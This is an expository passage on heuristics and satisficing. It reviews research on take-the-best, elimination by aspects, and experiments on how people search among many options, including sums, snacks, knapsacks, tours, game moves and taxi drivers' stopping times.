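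### Heuristics as Bayesian inference

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) argue that ignoring information is not what makes heuristics succeed. In Bayesian regression, a researcher starts with prior beliefs about the cues' weights and revises them using the data. If the prior beliefs are very weak, the result is ordinary regression. Parpart and colleagues proved that the method makes the same decisions as tallying when prior beliefs of one kind become infinitely strong, and the same decisions as take-the-best when prior beliefs of another kind do. In all their simulations, prior beliefs of intermediate strength produced the best predictions.

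For example, when the café owner has twenty weeks of records, the separate averages and the single average both have an error of 20, excluding noise. If the owner predicts the midpoint between them, the error falls to 12. The midpoint has less bias than the single average and less variance than the separate ones.

Others have also formulated take-the-best in terms of probability. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, turn it into a statistical model that a person could learn from data. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) concludes that an agent unsure of its information's reliability should consider the cues in order of validity and ignore all those after a certain point. It treats this procedure as equivalent in structure to take-the-best.

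These results count against the claim that using less information is an advantage in itself. When computing power is not a constraint, giving weak evidence a small weight is generally better than ignoring it. But there are still good practical reasons to use heuristics. Someone comparing two cities in their head can look for one good reason but is unlikely to fit a Bayesian regression. The heuristic may also be nearly as accurate, as long as its assumptions suit the environment.

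### Choosing the heuristic

Gigerenzer calls a person's collection of heuristics an adaptive toolbox. The person has to decide which heuristic to use, and in 2010 Andreas Glöckner, Tilmann Betsch and Nicola Schindler objected that nobody had specified exactly how people do this. Julian Marewski replied that the critics' own model could not solve the problem either, and the critics answered that it did not need to. Katsikopoulos and Lan, who describe this exchange, thought it made little progress.

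Gigerenzer and Brighton's partial answer is that memory often limits which heuristics a person can use. A visitor to Wimbledon who has heard of Andy Roddick but not of his opponent, Tommy Robredo, can bet on the familiar name but doesn't know enough about Robredo to compare the two on other cues. Someone who has heard of both players can't decide by recognition and has to use another method. If only a few heuristics are available, a person could also learn by trial and error which works best, as the fishing crew did with the bay and the headland, but this takes many similar problems and reliable feedback.

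Constructing a good heuristic is harder than choosing from a short list. There are 362,880 ways to order nine cues and about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to order twenty. In 2006 Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon proved that finding the order that makes the fewest mistakes on known cases is NP-hard. Take-the-best avoids this problem by ranking each cue on its own validity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that the average of 2.4 cues leaves out the work of calculating and sorting these validities. To rank the cues exactly for the German cities, a person would first have to know the populations of many cities. The objection has less force if a rough order is enough, and random order lowered the accuracy of Gigerenzer and Goldstein's simulated people by only about one percentage point on average.

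In *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018), Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues proved that adapting a whole toolbox of heuristics to an environment can be intractable, whether by evolution, learning or both. Rich and colleagues later extended this argument. A heuristic can therefore be easy to use but hard to find, like the best chess program in Russell and Subramanian's theory. As with other hardness results, this one concerns worst cases, so people may still have good heuristics for the problems they usually face.

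### Two options or many

Most tests of take-the-best and tallying compare two given options, such as two cities or two schools, so they provide little evidence about how to search through a vast number of options.

Someone could use take-the-best on a longer list by comparing each option with the best so far. A list of 1,000 flats would take 999 comparisons, which is manageable, but comparing 10^60 plans this way would be impossible. With enough options, the cues would also fail to tell many of them apart. Nine yes-or-no cues can produce only 512 different descriptions, so a million options would average nearly 2,000 per description, and the person would have to guess among those that tied for best.

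Elimination by aspects, which Tversky proposed in 1972, is better suited to long lists. The person starts with the most important attribute, rejects every option that falls below the threshold for it, and continues with the next attribute until only one option remains. If each requirement rules out half of the remaining options, ten requirements reduce 1,000 flats to about one. Eighty would do the same for 10^24 plans, but only if the person could apply them without examining each plan. This is sometimes possible, as when a traveller who refuses to fly rejects every itinerary that includes a flight without listing any of them.

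A fast-and-frugal tree can also help a satisficer by making each option quicker to check. If an employer can reject most candidates after two questions instead of eight, each rejection takes about a quarter of the time. But the tree does not reduce the number of candidates the employer has to check.

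## How people choose when options are too many to compare

Some researchers have given people lists of up to forty options, or puzzles with thousands of possible answers, and recorded how they searched as well as what they chose. The record of the search matters because people who satisfice can make the same final choices as people who don't.

### Why final choices are not enough

Lecture slides from Columbia University use two cases to explain why researchers need data beyond people's choices to tell whether they are satisficing. Suppose a diner always considers dishes in the same order and takes the first that is good enough, or the best one if none is. The diner's choices match those of someone with a fixed ranking of dishes, in which the satisfactory ones come first, in the order the diner considers them, and the rest follow in order of quality. If the order can change between meals,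 any choices are consistent with satisficing, because every dish might be good enough and the diner might have considered the chosen one first.

Several other theories also predict that people will sometimes miss the best option.

| Theory | What the person does | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Takes the first option above a threshold | The person stops on reaching the option they choose |
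| Optimal stopping | Does the same, using the best possible threshold | The threshold responds correctly to the cost of searching |
| Noisy maximisation | Considers every option but misjudges some | The person looks at everything and sometimes swaps a better option for a worse one |
| Limited attention | Takes the best of the options they notice | Removing an option they had not noticed changes nothing |
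| Fixed-size sample | Decides in advance how many options to look at | The options seen so far do not affect whether the person continues |

Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, derives two predictions for when researchers can see which options a satisficer looks at. The satisficer should choose the last option they looked at, unless they have looked at everything. The value of the best option so far should predict whether they keep searching.

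### Choosing from a list of sums

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, asked students to choose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums, each made up of three or seven additions and subtractions written in words. Each sum paid its total in dollars, about $4 on average and at most $35.

In the main experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. The researchers paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment, which the students learned only afterwards. This gave them a reason to switch to a better sum as soon as they found one.

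New selections were usually worth more than the ones they replaced, and only 10% of rounds included a switch to a worse sum. For each type of list, Caplin and colleagues estimated the threshold that best separated the selections where students stopped from those where they continued. These thresholds accounted for about 86% of decisions with short sums and 78% with long ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

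| Sums on the list | Operations in each | Students missed the best sum | Predicted by noisy maximisation | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | 8% | $9.54 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | 20% | $11.18 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | 25% | $15.54 |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | 32% | $6.36 |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | 38% | $9.95 |
| 40 | 7 | 81% | 44% | $10.84 |

Noisy maximisation predicted the students' choices poorly. Even with the size of its errors fitted to those choices, it predicted too few missed sums and too many switches to worse sums.

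The students' thresholds partly matched the predictions of optimal stopping. They were lower for long sums, as they should be if long sums take more effort. But they were higher for longer lists, even though the length of the list should not affect the best threshold. The best threshold should also have fallen during each round, because it became more likely that the moment that counted for payment had already passed, but Caplin and colleagues found little evidence that students' thresholds fell in this way. They suggest that students may have been following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where a longer list is a reason to look at more options to find out what is available.

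However, the researchers could not tell that a student had continued searching unless the student then selected something else. A student who read several more sums and found nothing better would seem to have stopped at the earlier selection.

This can make it look as if a student has a threshold when there is none. Suppose a student always reads five more sums after each selection, whatever the selected sum is worth, and thirty sums are still unread. The next five are likely to include a sum worth more than $5, but unlikely to include one worth more than $15. If we leave out rounds where the student already has the best sum on the list, as Caplin and colleagues did, the student will seem to stop at 18% of $5 sums and 78% of $15 sums. Students who read more sums on longer lists before giving up would also seem to have higher thresholds on those lists. The experiment is good evidence that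 people evaluate options one at a time and miss some of them, but weaker evidence that they stop at a threshold.

### Following people's eyes

Eye tracking fills part of this gap by recording options that people look at but don't select. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) gave 41 hungry students three seconds to choose from 4, 9 or 16 snacks on a screen. The students had already rated each snack from −5 to 5, and at the end they could eat one of the snacks they had chosen. When the screen showed 16 snacks, they looked at five or six on average and chose the best of these 69% of the time.

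The chance that a student stopped looking after seeing a snack rose gradually with the snack's rating and never exceeded 50%, even during the first two seconds, when there was still time to look further. If each student had a fixed threshold, that student's chance of stopping should jump from almost zero to 100% when a snack's rating reaches it. Differences between students' thresholds could explain the gradual rise, but not why so many students kept looking after seeing a snack with the highest rating, which should meet any threshold that can be met.

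Reutskaja and colleagues found that a hybrid rule fitted better. Under this rule, the chance of stopping increases with both the time spent and the value of the best snack seen so far. When the search ends, the person usually chooses that snack.

Time pressure was not the only reason people behaved this way. In *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, Thomas, Molter and Krajbich (2021) had 49 people each make 200 choices from sets of 9 to 36 snacks, with no time limit. People chose the last snack they had looked at only 45% of the time, and the figure was almost the same when they hadn't looked at every snack. This contradicts Dean's first prediction. But they chose the highest-rated snack they had seen 84% of the time.

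Thomas and colleagues compared several models of these choices. The model that fitted the most people was a form of satisficing in which the point at which people stop is partly random and looking at a snack makes it more attractive. A model in which people continually compare snacks until one is far enough ahead fitted about as well, and better explained why people tended to choose the snack they had looked at longest. Both models differ greatly from Simon's procedure, in which the agent has no reason to return to an earlier option unless the threshold falls.

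*A Satisficing Choice Model* (2012) is more favourable to Simon. The researchers recorded how people searched through packets of noodles and fitted a model in which a shopper rejects any product that fails one of several requirements. The results strongly supported the satisficing stopping rule. The model was also better at predicting choices it had not been fitted to than a multinomial logit, a standard statistical model in which a product's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. But a standard logit assumes that shoppers consider every product, so it might have done worse because shoppers missed some, whether or not they applied such requirements.

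De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2012) studied search outside the laboratory in *Testing Models of Consumer Search Using Data on Web Browsing*, using records of people's online browsing and purchases. Shoppers often went back to a shop they had already visited, and the prices they had seen did not affect whether they kept searching. They concluded that a fixed-size sample described this behaviour better than one-at-a-time search by shoppers who know the distribution of prices. A satisficer with a falling threshold might also return to an earlier shop, but should still be more likely to stop after seeing a low price.

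Some of the disagreement between these studies may come from how hard the options were to judge. A glance at a familiar snack takes about a third of a second, so people can look around and go back to earlier options with almost no effort. Adding up seven numbers takes more effort, which gives people more reason to stop once they have found a good sum.

### Looking one step ahead

People who search one option at a time also have to decide what to examine next. Weitzman solved this problem for Pandora's boxes, so researchers can check whether people follow his rule. In *Costly Information Acquisition*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006) gave 129 students ten games with three projects each. In one game, the first project paid $1 for certain, the second had a 9% chance of paying $21, and the third had a 76% chance of paying $10. It cost $1 to find out whether a risky project would pay out.

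Under Weitzman's rule, the student should investigate the second project first, because its reservation value is $9.89 and the third's is $8.68. A student following the one-step rule, who treats each investigation as if it were the last, would start with the third. Compared with taking the certain dollar, investigating the third project gains 0.76 × $9 − $1 = $5.84 on average, while investigating the second gains 0.09 × $20 − $1 = $0.80. In the five games where the two rules disagreed, 63% of first moves fitted the one-step rule and 34% fitted Weitzman's.

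The students had little to gain from the better rule. In this game, starting with the second project is worth about $7.11 and starting with the third about $7.03, so the mistake costs about eight cents. The experiment shows how people search when a shortcut is nearly as good as the optimum, but they might learn to look further ahead if the mistake cost them more.

Gabaix and colleagues also ran an experiment where nobody could compute the best search. Students chose among eight goods with ten attributes each, and a good's value was the sum of its attributes. They could see the first attribute of every good but had to open a box on the screen to see any of the other nine, and only one box could be open at a time. In one part of the experiment, they had between 10 and 49 seconds for each choice. In another, they had 25 minutes to make as many choices as they liked.

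To search optimally, a student would have to keep track of seventeen quantities at once, which Gabaix and colleagues say would overwhelm a supercomputer. Under the one-step rule, the student looks at one good at a time and considers how far its value is from its closest rival's and how much its hidden attributes could change that gap. Suppose a good is 51 cents behind the leader, and the values in its next three boxes have a combined standard deviation of 63 cents. Opening them improves the final choice by 7.5 cents on average, or 2.5 cents per box. The student opens whichever boxes offer the most per box and moves on to another choice when none is worth the time.

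A single step can include several boxes for the same good, so this rule sometimes avoids the mistake of the dispatcher who saw no point in checking either the bridge or the road alone. Gabaix and colleagues found that the rule predicted the overall pattern of boxes that students opened. They also calculated that it does at least 91% as well as a perfect search when time is limited. In *Bounded Rationality and Directed Cognition*, Gabaix and Laibson (2005) had reported that a similar rule explained play in complex one-person games better than a model of a rational player for whom thinking takes no time or effort.

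The rule's threshold applies to the value of more searching, not to the value of the good. A person following it may keep comparing two excellent goods because they are almost equal, and may stop early with a poor one because the others are clearly worse. Simon's agent would stop in the first case and keep searching in the second.

### Packing a knapsack

A problem that is hard for a computer may not be hard for a person. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* treats this as an open question, because nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes.

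Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack problems, in which they chose items to get the highest total value within a weight limit. Participants had two attempts at each problem, with up to four minutes per attempt, and earned more the closer they came to the best value. They found the best knapsack in 37% of attempts. On average, they tried only 14 of about 1,400 ways to fill the knapsack. Trying that many at random would have found the best one about 10% of the time. Their submitted knapsacks averaged 97.4% of the best value, compared with 85.3% for a random full knapsack.

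People seemed to begin by choosing the items with the most value for their weight, and then to swap items to look for improvements. They were less likely to find the best combination of items in knapsack problems where the first rule worked poorly. Murawski and Bossaerts measured how poorly it worked by counting how many items a person would have to choose by trial before the rule could fill the remaining space correctly. The success rate ranged from 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest.

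Yet people came closer to the best value in the harder problems, possibly because these had many knapsacks worth almost as much as the best one, which made it easy to get close but hard to find the best. With only eight problems, the pattern could also be partly due to chance.

Murawski and Bossaerts think their results are evidence against both optimal stopping and satisficing. On average, people's knapsacks stopped improving after a fairly short time, but people kept searching. Someone weighing costs and benefits should have stopped then, and so should someone who had reached a threshold. People whose thresholds were too high to reach should have continued until time ran out, but this happened in only 12 of 320 attempts.

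This argument counts against a fixed threshold but not against Simon's theory, in which the threshold falls when a search goes badly. Someone who hopes for a better knapsack, looks for another minute and then settles for the one they have would behave as these people did. The people who found the best knapsack also did not seem to realise that they had.

In *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (2024), people faced a satisficer's version of the knapsack problem. They had to say whether any set of items within the weight limit would reach a given value, and were right 78% of the time on average. In a related experiment in 2021, Juan Pablo Franco and colleagues found that people spent longer on the kinds of problem predicted in theory to be hard, but still did worse on them. As with the school timetable, the hard problems have a target close to the limit of what is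 usually possible.

### Drawing short tours

People are good at the travelling salesman problem when they can see the cities as dots on a page. In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod found that untrained people drew tours of ten or twenty dots that were typically within a few per cent of the shortest. In 2006 Matthew Dry and colleagues found that, on maps of up to 120 dots, the time people took rose roughly in proportion to the number of dots, although the number of possible tours rises far faster.

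These people evidently did not compare tours. The shortest tour on a flat map never crosses itself and visits the dots on the outer boundary in order. A person who can see the boundary can start with a rough loop and bend it inwards to reach the remaining dots, which rules out nearly all tours without considering any of them.

The result depends on how the problem looks. A table of the same distances would present the same mathematical problem as the map, but it would give people no outline to follow. These experiments are therefore better evidence that people can use visible structure than that they have a good general method for problems with many options.

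### Planning several moves ahead

A person planning a sequence of moves has to stop considering most possible sequences early. In 2012 Quentin Huys and colleagues studied this with a maze of six positions. Each position allowed two moves, and each move gained or lost a known amount. There are 256 possible sequences of eight moves, so people could not easily check them all in their heads.

Huys and colleagues fitted several models of planning to people's choices. In the models that fit best, people tended to stop evaluating a sequence of moves as soon as it reached a large loss. They may therefore miss a larger gain that comes next, such as a gain of 140 points after a loss of 70. People kept stopping early even when it lost them many points, and a general dislike of losses was not enough to explain this.

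This resembles Simon's agent with a separate threshold for each attribute, except that here each step of the plan has to be acceptable. Checking each step makes planning much easier, because rejecting one early move rules out every sequence that begins with it.

In 2023 Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied a much larger problem, a game with about 10^16 possible positions in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. In their model, a player gives each position a rough score based on patterns such as three pieces in a row, looks first at the most promising continuation, and ignores moves that score well below the best. The player also overlooks some patterns by chance.

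The model predicted people's moves, and the researchers also checked it against response times and eye movements. According to the model, better players planned further ahead and overlooked less, both in the laboratory and among users of a mobile game. Nobody can observe planning depth directly, so this conclusion depends on the model being roughly right. But it fits Simon's account of chess, in which players can search selectively because they recognise what matters.

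These players use rough scores to pick out a few moves worth considering, then compare those moves with each other. Whether they ignore a move depends on how good the alternatives look, so they are not simply taking the first move above a fixed threshold.

### When taxi drivers go home

Taxi drivers who set their own hours have to decide after each trip whether to keep working. One simple rule is to stop once they reach a certain income. Suppose a driver aims for $240 a day and earns $30 an hour on good days and $20 an hour on bad ones. The driver works eight hours on a good day and twelve on a bad one, and earns $480 in total. Working ten hours on each day would have earned $500 for the same 20 hours.

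In 1997 Colin Camerer and colleagues found that New York drivers tended to work fewer hours on days with higher hourly earnings, as this rule predicts. In 2005 Henry Farber found in other New York records that the hours a driver had already worked predicted stopping better than the income so far. In 2011 Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalysed Farber's data and found support for a model in which drivers have targets for both hours and income. In 2015 Farber used a much larger set of records, from 2009 to 2013, and found that drivers generally worked longer when earnings were higher.

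The larger study suggests that strict income targets are uncommon. A target for hours is harder to rule out, because a driver who always stops after ten hours looks much like one who gets tired after about ten hours and weighs tiredness against income. To tell them apart, researchers would need data from days when earnings late in the shift were unusually high. On those days, only the driver who weighs tiredness against income should stay out longer.

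### Recovering what people want

Economists often want to infer people's preferences from their final choices alone. They can check which theories fit the choices, and how easily each theory would fit choices made at random. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) developed a way to do this for two popular theories, limited attention and shortlisting. In shortlisting, a person uses one criterion to eliminate some options and a second to choose among the rest.

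The calculation is difficult even with four options, because limited attention alone allows about 630 million combinations of a ranking and a pattern of attention. Akgün and Gerasimou used constraint programming, which rules out large groups of combinations by logic instead of checking each one. They applied it to two experimental datasets, one with choices from 11 menus of up to four options and one with choices from 16 menus of up to five.

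Most people's choices fitted a single ranking perfectly. Among the rest, limited attention explained the choices of more people than shortlisting did, but it would also have fitted more sets of random choices. The study did not test satisficing. The people whose choices fitted a single ranking could include satisficers, because someone who always considers options in the same order would also make choices that fit one.

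A theory can fit a person's choices perfectly and still leave their preferences unclear. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea, but picks tea when all three are available. In one version of limited attention, this person may like tea best but overlook it when the only alternative is juice. In another, they may like tea least. They choose it over coffee because they overlook coffee whenever tea is available, and they choose it from all three because they notice only tea. Akgün and Gerasimou narrow the possibilities by preferring explanations in which people overlook as little as possible, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't establish what the person noticed.

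Researchers can also ask people for their thresholds. In *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016) had 298 students divide money between a safe investment and a risky one. Some first had to state the lowest chance of winning a €14 prize that they would accept if the risky investment succeeded, and the lowest they would accept if it failed. A student who stated 80% and chose an investment that provided a 90% chance received an 80% chance. If the investment provided only 75%, the student had no chance of the prize and received €4.

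Students therefore had a reason to set thresholds that were high but achievable, and the researchers could check directly whether a choice met them. But the method can't show whether people would have used thresholds without being asked to set them.

### From forty options to billions

Most of these experiments involve very few options compared with planning. A patient participant could read all forty sums or look at all thirty-six snacks, and the researchers provided the list. A person planning a career has to think of the options first, and may never think of the best ones. An experiment that provides the options can't measure how much this matters.

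Some of the findings probably carry over to larger problems. Thomas and colleagues found that people looked at a smaller share of the snacks as the number increased, and this share must be tiny when there are billions of options. Forgetting should also become a bigger problem. In the three-second experiment, when the best snack students had seen was the last new one they had looked at, they chose it 83% of the time, compared with only 38% if they had looked at four others since. If people can't reliably return to earlier options, they have more reason to take a good one when they see it. They could also write down the best one so far, which the students had no time to do.

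Tests based on final choices become impractical much sooner. Four options form 11 menus of two or more, but twenty form more than a million, which is too many to show anyone in an experiment. Researchers who want to study larger problems therefore have to rely on models of how people search. The four-in-a-row game is the best example, because it has far too many positions for anyone to examine and the model predicts eye movements and response times as well as moves. But players get a clear result within minutes and can play hundreds of times, whereas someone choosing a career gets few attempts and may wait years to find out how each one went.
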